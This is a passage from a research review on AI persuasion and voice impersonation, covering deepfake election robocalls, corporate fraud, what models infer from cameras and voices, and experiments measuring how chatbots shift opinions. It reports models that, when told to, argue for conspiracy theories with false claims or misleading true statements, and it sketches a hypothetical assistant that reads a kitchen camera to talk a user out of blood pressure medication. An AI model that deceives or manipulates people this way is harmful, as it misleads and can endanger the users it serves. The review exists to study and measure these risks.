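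Almost all of these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In Groh's last experiment, 200 people instead wrote down whatever came to mind after each speech, which is probably closer to the situation of someone answering an ordinary phone call. They voiced suspicion about 13.0% of the fabricated audio clips and 8.6% of the real ones, so much of their suspicion of the fabricated audio might have arisen even if the clips had been real. For video with sound, the figures were 32.4% for fabricated clips and 6% for real ones.

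### Impersonation in elections

Kramer's robocall gave listeners more to judge by than most experiments do. It lasted 40 seconds, while clips in Barrington's study averaged about five, and it imitated one of the best-known voices in the country. Nobody knows how many people believed it or stayed home because of it. Biden won the primary through write-in votes, but he might have won by more without the calls. The clearest consequences were legal, including new rules on AI voices and a $1 million fine for the phone company that transmitted the calls.

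A few months earlier, two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake. Progressive Slovakia came second, but the result doesn't show that the recording swung the election, because the parties differed in many ways and there was no comparable electorate that hadn't heard it. The recording has still become a standard example of AI swinging an election.

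Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She went on to win easily. Neither her victory nor Šimečka's defeat shows whether the fakes influenced voters. There is also no good evidence that fabricated audio of the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu changed any votes.

### Impersonation in corporate fraud

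Fraud leaves clearer evidence of deception because the victim sends money. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after a finance employee joined what looked like a video conference with the chief financial officer and other executives. Everyone else on the call was fake, according to a security manager quoted in *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026).

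In the largest recent alleged case, prosecutors in New York announced charges on November 5, 2026, against three men over impersonations that they say took $129 million from companies (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). The alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026, and the men have not yet been extradited. The prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence" but don't identify it further.

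*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes how the fraud allegedly worked. A fake chief executive contacted an employee, usually in the accounts department, and asked for help with a confidential deal. The employee was told to contact a lawyer at a large international firm, who was also fake and gave payment instructions. One of the accused kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call," meant to stop victims from discussing the matter with colleagues.

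The script may have mattered as much as the voices. Secrecy kept the employee from making the easiest check, which was to ask a colleague. The employee probably didn't know the lawyer, so the lawyer's voice needed to be plausible more than familiar. Some victims might have paid after an ordinary phone call or a forged email, so the $129 million can't all be attributed to cloning.

We can also learn little about political persuasion from these cases. An employee who believes she is talking to her boss has a reason to obey even if she thinks the deal is foolish, but a voter fooled by a fake Biden does not have to obey him and may dislike him.

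The frequency of such attacks is hard to establish. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner, 41% of corporate security chiefs reported deepfake attacks in the past year (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*). The security manager in Mashabane's article puts the share of organizations at 62%. Neither figure measures successful fraud. Firms can report only the attacks they noticed, and if their staff are no better at telling real voices from fake ones than the players in Müller and Choong's game, some of the reported attacks were probably real people on the phone.

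## What a model can learn from a user's camera and voice, and whether tailoring helps

On a video call, an AI caller could infer things about a voter from her face, her kitchen and the tiredness in her voice, and tailor its arguments to her. This helps the caller only if its guesses are right and if tailored arguments persuade people more than generic ones. Models guess some things about people very accurately and others little better than chance, and experiments in text suggest that tailoring adds little.

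### How a model processes a camera feed

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces of words that it represents as lists of numbers. Most systems cut a picture into square patches, and an encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers in the same format. An image 768 pixels wide and high, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches. The model processes the converted patches together with the user's question, then writes its answer one token at a time, as it would in a text chat.

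The system takes still frames from live video at intervals, so the model can miss something that happens between frames. A shared screen also reaches the model as a series of images. The model has to read any text from these images, and it may misread small print if the system has shrunk them to save computing power.

A camera captures everything in view, not only what a user would choose to disclose in a typed question. A user who shares her screen to ask about a recipe may also reveal an email notification, which the model can use in its answer.

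### Inferences from images

Models can often work out where someone took a photo. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Where You Think* on 525 ordinary outdoor photos, after removing any with famous landmarks or other direct signs of the location. They had each model list visual clues, then narrow the location from a broad region to a point on the map. Gemini-3-Flash got within 1 km for 25.7% of the photos and within 25 km for 58.5%, at about 17 cents per photo. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 17.0% and 48.4%. General features such as climate and vegetation mostly helped identify the region, while small, distinctive details often revealed the exact spot. Indoor scenes have fewer such clues, so these figures don't apply to them.

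Images are much easier for a model to locate when they come with verbal clues. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, a 2025 test on Korean street images, a LLaMA model located 28% of images to within 20 km without a caption and 83% with a caption that contained explicit clues. A user on a live call may supply similar clues by talking about what she is showing.

Photos also reveal personal traits. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, had models profile 251 volunteers from ten photos each. With a detailed prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 85.6 out of 100 for age, 86.3 for region and 79.1 for income. Near misses earned partial credit, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. The volunteers had also chosen photos that hinted at the traits being profiled, which a glimpse of someone's kitchen may not do. With five photos instead of ten, the model's average score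 across all traits fell from 79.7 to 62.2.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports much lower scores for income when models profiled synthetic social media users. None scored above 6 out of 100, though Gemini reached 99.8 for sex. Adding images to the users' text raised the average score for age from 7.2 to 44.0. Partial credit and well-chosen photos probably explain much of the gap between 79 and 6 for income. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude and ChatGPT tended to overestimate people's social class.

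### Inferences from speech

Voice-cloning systems rely on a numerical description of a voice, which also contains clues about the speaker. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) trained small classifiers to guess four traits from such descriptions of celebrities' voices. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead asked general audio models simple questions, such as how old the speaker was. The table gives results for the best of these models, Qwen2-Audio.

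| Trait | Classifiers, one utterance (Rahman and colleagues) | Weighted guessing | Qwen2-Audio (Wang and colleagues) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99% | 55% | 98.1% | 49.9% |
| Age group | 76% | 71% | 68.0% | 17.3% |
| Accent | 64% | 39% | 39.6% | 4.9% |
| Profession | 53% | 42% | – | – |

Qwen2-Audio improved on guessing by far more than the classifiers did for age, even though it scored 68% and they scored 76%. The classifiers had only three age groups to choose from, and guessing in proportion to how common each group was would have scored 71%.

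Emotion is harder to infer when the words give no hint of it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested this with recordings of neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" spoken with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. For sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs, its accuracy was only 15.7%.

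Newer models seem to make better use of sound. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) asked models about the speaker, emotion and setting of a recording. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75.3% correctly, while 19 open models averaged 46.7%. Gemini's accuracy fell 27.7 points when a synthetic voice read the same words, so a good part of its success depended on the original sound.

A determined developer may be able to get better results from the open models than their poor scores suggest. Peng and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the activity in an early layer of Gemma-4 12B to tell which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch, with 97.9% accuracy. The model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. Extra training helped Gemma and another open model use the information they already had, raising their accuracy on questions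 about sound by 13 to 44 percentage points.

A persuader also needs the model to act on what it detects. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested this on four commercial voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. When the systems played a bank officer and a synthetic caller authorized a transfer in a frightened voice, they approved it in 19 of 20 runs. When they played an emergency dispatcher, they hung up every time on a crying caller who insisted nothing was wrong. Yet when the researchers asked how the speakers sounded, three of the four systems reliably identified the fear and distress.

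Instructions helped in one of these cases. When the researchers told the systems not to rely on words alone if the voice signaled distress or coercion, the systems escalated the frightened caller's transfer in 15 of 20 runs but still hung up on the crying caller in 19 of 20. So when the voter says "I voted in both last time" with doubt in her voice, a system like these might detect the doubt and still answer as if she were certain. A campaign could tell it to respond to her tone, but the results would be unreliable. GPT-Live, which came out a month after the study, may do better.

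### What products permit

Companies restrict some of these inferences. According to the GPT-4o System Card, OpenAI trained the model to refuse to guess traits that a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, and to hedge about ones it might reveal, such as accent. EU law also restricts emotion recognition in some settings. But these limits are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues note that vision models are more likely to refuse simple questions about private traits, but they saw no such refusals from audio models. The commercial models in Shi's study identified where photos were taken, even though a stalker could make the same request.

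A refusal also limits only what the model states. A model that refuses to estimate a user's income can still use the picture of her kitchen to steer her towards a cheaper product without explaining why. The company that builds an app on the model may instruct it to do this.

### A kitchen and a health claim

Suppose a company that sells food supplements offers a free cooking assistant. The voter points her phone at the kitchen counter and asks what she can make for dinner. Besides the vegetables, the camera captures a blood pressure monitor, a weekly pill box, a packet of low-sodium salt and several store-brand groceries. From these, the model infers that she has high blood pressure, takes tablets for it and is on a tight budget.

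The assistant praises her for cutting down on salt, then tells her that people in her position can often replace their tablets with beetroot capsules and save money. This is false, and stopping her prescribed medicine could put her at risk of a stroke. But the advice fits what she is already trying to do, and it comes from an assistant that has just helped her with dinner. A generic sales pitch, by contrast, might claim that the capsules are good for the heart.

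The pitch depends on three guesses, about the voter's blood pressure, her tablets and her budget. If each guess is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time (0.8³). For example, the monitor might belong to her mother, who visits on weekends. The voter would then wonder why a cooking assistant was talking about tablets, and might start to suspect an ulterior motive.

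### When the model misreads what it sees or hears

A model can also mislead the voter when nobody intends it to. Suppose she holds a jar of sauce up to the camera and asks whether it contains nuts. The label is blurred, but the model has learned what such jars usually contain, so it tells her that this one is nut-free. A model generates likely words whether it draws on the picture or its training, so its answer can sound just as confident when it has misread the label. She can check the jar herself if she thinks to, but a blind user can't, and may depend on the camera for this task.

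An explanation that sounds expert is poor evidence that a model has seen or heard correctly. In the voice studies, GPT Realtime 2 identified an Australian accent as Italian when the voice read a passage about Italy, and cited features of pronunciation that the recording didn't contain. When older-sounding voices read lines written for a small child, it put the speakers' age at around five. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio correctly identified a Scottish accent, but when the researchers also asked for its reasoning, it changed its answer to American and gave a detailed but useless explanation.

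People can cause such errors on purpose. To protect users' privacy, Shi and colleagues developed software that replaces a few revealing details in a photo with ones that suggest a different place. It cut the share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash located within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8%, and raised the typical error from tens of kilometers to more than a thousand. Someone could use the same method to make a model misinform its users about where a news photo was taken.

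### Does tailoring make arguments more persuasive?

The most precise estimate of how much tailoring helps comes from text experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested three ways of personalizing a conversation. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's prompt. The second was to train models on earlier conversations labeled with this information and nine demographic and political details. The third was to use another model, trained on the same kinds of data, to pick the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

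*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no benefit from tailoring static messages. GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people, with or without information about the recipient. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

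*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. Nine hundred people took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters, human and AI, received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds than a human debater of increasing the opponent's agreement. If the human's odds are even, GPT-4's are 1.81 to 1, which means it succeeds about 64% of the time. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) accordingly describes GPT-4 as beating a human in about two-thirds of trials.

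*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly describes the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. The figure combines the effect of tailoring with any difference between GPT-4 and an ordinary person debating under a time limit. GPT-4 without personal facts did not reliably beat the human debaters, which hints that tailoring helped but doesn't show by how much.

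The size of the studies may explain some of the remaining disagreement. With 900 people spread over several conditions, only a large measured difference will be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to be an overestimate. Salvi's 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 161% higher odds. Hackenburg and colleagues' far larger sample let them measure a gain of less than half a point.

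The format of the conversations could also matter. In a free-flowing chat, people reveal their concerns as they argue, so even a model without a profile can tailor its replies, and a profile adds less than it would in a short, structured debate. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring even in single messages, where the model can't learn anything from the reader. The small gain in the largest study is therefore the best guide for political arguments in text. In the invented phone experiment, it would raise the call's effect from 9 points to about 9.4.

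Wrong guesses can cancel out such a small gain. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose a correct guess adds 0.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 1 point. Tailoring then helps only if the model guesses right more than 71% of the time (1 ÷ 1.4). With a single utterance, the classifiers in the table would exceed that rate for gender and age group but not for accent or profession.

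### Tailoring by sight or sound

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model persuades people better by tailoring its arguments to their surroundings or tone of voice. Text studies found small gains from tailoring arguments to demographic facts, but they don't show how much this other kind of tailoring would help. A view of someone's kitchen might be more useful than those facts, especially for making a health claim.

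In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and talk to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and their pupil size, which cameras in the headset measured. Participants moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position in these conversations than in the others, on a scale from 1 to 7. They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

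On a 0 to 100 scale, 0.57 would be about 9.5 points, more than the entire effect of an untailored conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 18 points, so the true gain could be far smaller. When sensing was on, the chatbot also had different instructions, to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt to them. It asked fewer questions in that condition, which could have made it more persuasive whether or not it read people's feelings correctly. To test whether the signals themselves mattered, researchers could give the chatbot the same instructions but another participant's measurements. They could test a kitchen camera the same way, by showing the model either the user's kitchen or a stranger's.

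Other researchers have tailored the messenger's appearance instead of the argument. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, subtly blended political candidates' faces with those of individual voters. In three studies with more than 1,000 Americans, this similarity affected how voters judged the candidates. A video avatar could in principle use the same technique from a single image of the user, though these experiments used pictures of candidates and did not test persuasion in conversation.

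The evidence that copying people's movements helps persuade them is weaker. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), a virtual speaker was more persuasive when it repeated the listener's head movements four seconds later. *Human, Chameleon or Nodding Dog?* (Zhang and Healey, 2018) tested a similar speaker that copied people's nods and found no such advantage.

Research on voices mostly concerns trust and liking. Early studies reviewed in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) found that people judged a computer voice to be more expert when it shared their linguistic background, even if it performed no better. But Americans sometimes found a British accent more credible than their own, so a caller that copied a voter's accent might be less credible than one that used a different accent.

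## How persuasive AI is in text, and why

Anything a voice adds to persuasion comes on top of what a model can already do by typing. The best estimate of that baseline comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments, which covered 19 models. Reading GPT-4o's 200-word message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation added 2.94. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. (The article gives the first gain as 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

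A static message was therefore about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation. The conversation's advantage may not come entirely from the model's ability to reply, because a nine-minute chat also contains far more argument than a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although its smaller sample made a three-point gain harder to detect.

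Campaign ads are a more realistic comparison for a chatbot. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned people to watch a 30- to 60-second campaign video, chat by text with one of four models, or watch an unrelated video. The issue was whether immigrants in the US illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition. The ad raised the share in favor by 13.5 percentage points and the chats by 20.3. (Changes in the share of people in favor aren't comparable with points on a 0 to 100 scale.) The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, people assigned to that ad saw a blank page.

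Text was more persuasive than video in this experiment, but that does not show the medium made the difference, because the chat could answer objections and gave people a median of 614 words to read.

### Three elections

People's opinions about tuition fees are probably easier to change than their votes for president. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested text chats before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In each country, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. The 2,306 US participants talked to models told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*.

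Afterwards, people said how they would vote if the election were that day. Those who had talked to a pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to a pro-Trump model. Measured the same way, the pro-Trump model raised support for Trump by 2.2 points. The effects were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki). They may have been smaller in the US because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier.

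These figures overstate what one campaign could gain, because the comparison group had just heard the opposite case. From before the conversation to after it, the pro-Harris model raised support for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Carney model raised support for Carney by 5.0.

In the US, the models also made their candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, by a little over 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. They had no detectable effect on opponents' stated likelihood of voting. Changes in preference, however, came mostly from people who had opposed the candidate.

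### Why more facts persuade more

To find out what makes a model persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave it one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they instructed it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to imitate deep canvassing, a doorstep technique built on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Conversations with the most effective prompt, which was to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

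The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for release. Tailoring, by comparison, added less than half a point.

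A model's size mattered less than the later stages of its training. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of similar size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed those later stages. The researchers also improved a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at every turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to spread falsehoods could run such a model without any company's safeguards.

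The most persuasive conditions also tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

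The falsehoods themselves don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin's, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation for the falsehoods is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of good ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two studies, warn that models can spread uneven inaccuracies even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

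Two results fit poorly with the information density explanation. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy prompt and found that it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with and without it. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, telling the model to avoid facts reduced the shift towards Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, as the explanation predicts, but the same instruction made no reliable difference to the vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Facts seem to be a text model's most dependable means of persuasion, but asking for more of them doesn't always help.

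### AI against expert humans

If persuasion depends on producing many relevant facts quickly, a model should beat even very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations about UK policies and charitable giving. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI.

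| Persuader | Persuasive effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could open any of their old conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points.

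The chat software put the human persuaders at some disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text, as a canvasser with stock answers could, or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, so the study can't show how the AI would compare with a friend or a family doctor.

The last two rows of the table matter most for voice. Normally, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, although the conversations had almost as many turns as before.

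The changes in people's ratings of the AI fit the information density explanation. The limits lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by almost 12 points each, and their sense of being understood by about 7. The limits also made the AI seem more human. But the researchers changed length, delay and number of claims together, so they can't say which change removed the AI's advantage. They also don't know why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

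Speech limits length in a similar way, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud. But the delay is shorter, because a full-duplex model can start replying almost at once and say 55 words in around 20 seconds. An AI should therefore be able to give more facts in a phone call than the restricted AI could type, but fewer than the unrestricted AI could.

In these experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so the first few facts added more than later ones. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points when the AI made 12 claims instead of 37, or about 2.6 points for each halving. By this rough calculation, if an AI caller can fit in only half as many facts as a chatbot, its voice would have to add about 2.6 points for it to be equally persuasive.

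### Arguing for conspiracy theories

An effect that depends more on the number of claims than on their truth should also work for false conclusions. Participants in the debater study were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they felt the partner had lied.

Costello and colleagues tested the danger directly in text-based experiments on conspiracy theories. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, after a model argued for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. The experiments had no control group, but earlier studies with this design found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

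| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but instructing it to use only accurate arguments made it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was about two-thirds as persuasive as the standard model.

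The persuasion that remained came largely from using true statements to mislead, a tactic called paltering. For example, a model could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and leave the user to connect this with the white trails behind aircraft. A fact-checker checking each statement would find no false claims.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The other three recent models usually complied, despite their normal safeguards. Among these three, more lying did not mean more persuasion. Claude raised belief further than Gemini, although 41% of its claims for the conspiracies were false, compared with about 89% of Gemini's. Newer models have since replaced all four and may behave differently.

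Corrections worked very well. After the persuasive conversation, participants learned that the AI had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19 points, leaving participants about 6 points more skeptical than they were at the start. One participant was unsure about chemtrails, the theory that aircraft spray chemicals to control people. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after they talked to GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction.

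A campaign of deception would be much harder to correct. The participants immediately received a point-by-point correction and an admission that the AI had deceived them. A voter who has just taken a misleading phone call gets neither, and the people who could correct the claims may never learn what the caller told her.

Private belief was also easier to change than what people would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to post it. Talking to a model that argued against the theory cut the proportion willing to post in its favor by 24 percentage points. Models that argued for it raised that proportion by 9 points at most, and this increase could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their name is attached to it.

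### Opinions and actions

Kramer's robocall asked voters to stay at home, so its success depended more on what they did than on what they believed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a text conversation could get people to act. AI models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

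Conditions that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second it was 0.18. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.) With so few conditions, this is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. By a standard calculation, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 would fit the first result.

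The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of the petition, as in the earlier studies, but it was the worst of the eight at getting them to sign, raising signatures by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised them by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Lin's US experiment showed a similar split between changed preferences and higher turnout.

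Models can also persuade people to donate money. In their last experiment comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, using concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

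An experiment on voice AI that measures only opinions could therefore miss the effect that a campaign or a fraudster cares about most, which is whether people act. A warm voice might do little to change voters' views of a policy but still persuade people who already agree with it to vote or give money. It might equally have no effect. The text experiments show only that researchers need to measure both opinions and actions.

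### Paid participants and real voters

The main objection to all of this work is that participants were paid to sit at their computers and read what the AI wrote, whereas voters are busy and may not read it. The studies can address parts of this objection, but not the most important part.

Real petitions and donations make it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Lasting effects do too, because a person who was only being polite would have little reason to remember which side to favor. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had talked to the AI or a human expert about politics five to ten months earlier. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish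 from zero.

People who sign up for online studies may also be unusually easy to persuade. The AI's advantage over humans was statistically significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups, but everyone in those groups had volunteered for a study. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have put them on their guard, so it isn't clear whether a campaign that hid its purpose would do better or worse.

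The studies can't show that voters would give a campaign's chatbot this much attention. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, which suggests they found the conversation interesting. However, they had already set the time aside. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, where the political arguments came up only during ordinary chatbot use, the effect almost disappeared. The comparison with campaign ads has the same weakness, because it measured the ads' effect on people who had agreed to watch them.

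The effect can do harm even though it fades. A person has to stay persuaded for only a few minutes to donate or sign something, and for only a few days if a campaign calls just before an election, as Kramer did.

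## Experiments in which an AI persuades by voice

Researchers have tested AI persuasion in tens of thousands of typed conversations, but in only a few experiments with speech, and those test different things. Some compare an AI's voice with a person's, some compare one AI voice with another, and others compare spoken persuasion by an AI with no persuasion.

### AI voices against human voices

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024 while assessing the model's risks. Outside testers had got the model to repeat false claims aloud and produce conspiracy theories. They worried that such claims would be more persuasive in speech, especially if the model spoke with emotion or emphasis.

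The *GPT-4o System Card* reports an experiment on whether GPT-4o, a speech-to-speech model that took about a third of a second to reply on average, could shift people's political preferences. Just over 3,800 people took part. They lived in US states where three forecasters agreed that the Senate race wasn't close, presumably so that the experiment couldn't tip an election. Some heard a recorded clip voiced by the AI or by a person, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. The AI's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations.

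Each ratio has a different human benchmark, so the AI's conversation could have been more persuasive than its clip despite the lower ratio. Suppose the human clip moved people by 4 points and the human conversation by 6. The AI's clip would then have moved them by 3.1 points and its conversation by 3.9. The AI's conversation is more persuasive than its clip whenever a human conversation is more than 1.2 times as persuasive as a human clip (0.78 ÷ 0.65). OpenAI's written account gives neither the size of the human effects nor any margins of error, so the ratios alone don't show how persuasive the AI was.

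A week later, the effects had almost disappeared. The effect of the AI conversations was 0.8% and that of the AI clips was −0.72%, a very slight shift away from the side the clips argued for. OpenAI played participants the opposing case only after the follow-up survey, so that doesn't explain the fading. In the text experiments, by contrast, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, though those experiments concerned individual policies, not parties.

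OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and narrowly medium for text. These ratings do not show whether the model was less persuasive when it spoke, because the two tests differed. The voice test measured party preference, while the text test measured opinions on political topics and compared the AI with articles by professional writers, which the AI beat in three cases out of twelve. The voice test also left the outside testers' worry about emotional speech unresolved, because it compared the AI with people rather than comparing flat and emphatic deliveries.

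AI has improved a great deal since then, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that in text it is more persuasive than even champion debaters. Its lead may shrink in speech, because the humans typed only about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at about 150, and a phone call would also slow the AI to that pace. Since the AI's lead in text disappeared when it wrote at human speed and length, it might have little advantage over a skilled person on the phone.

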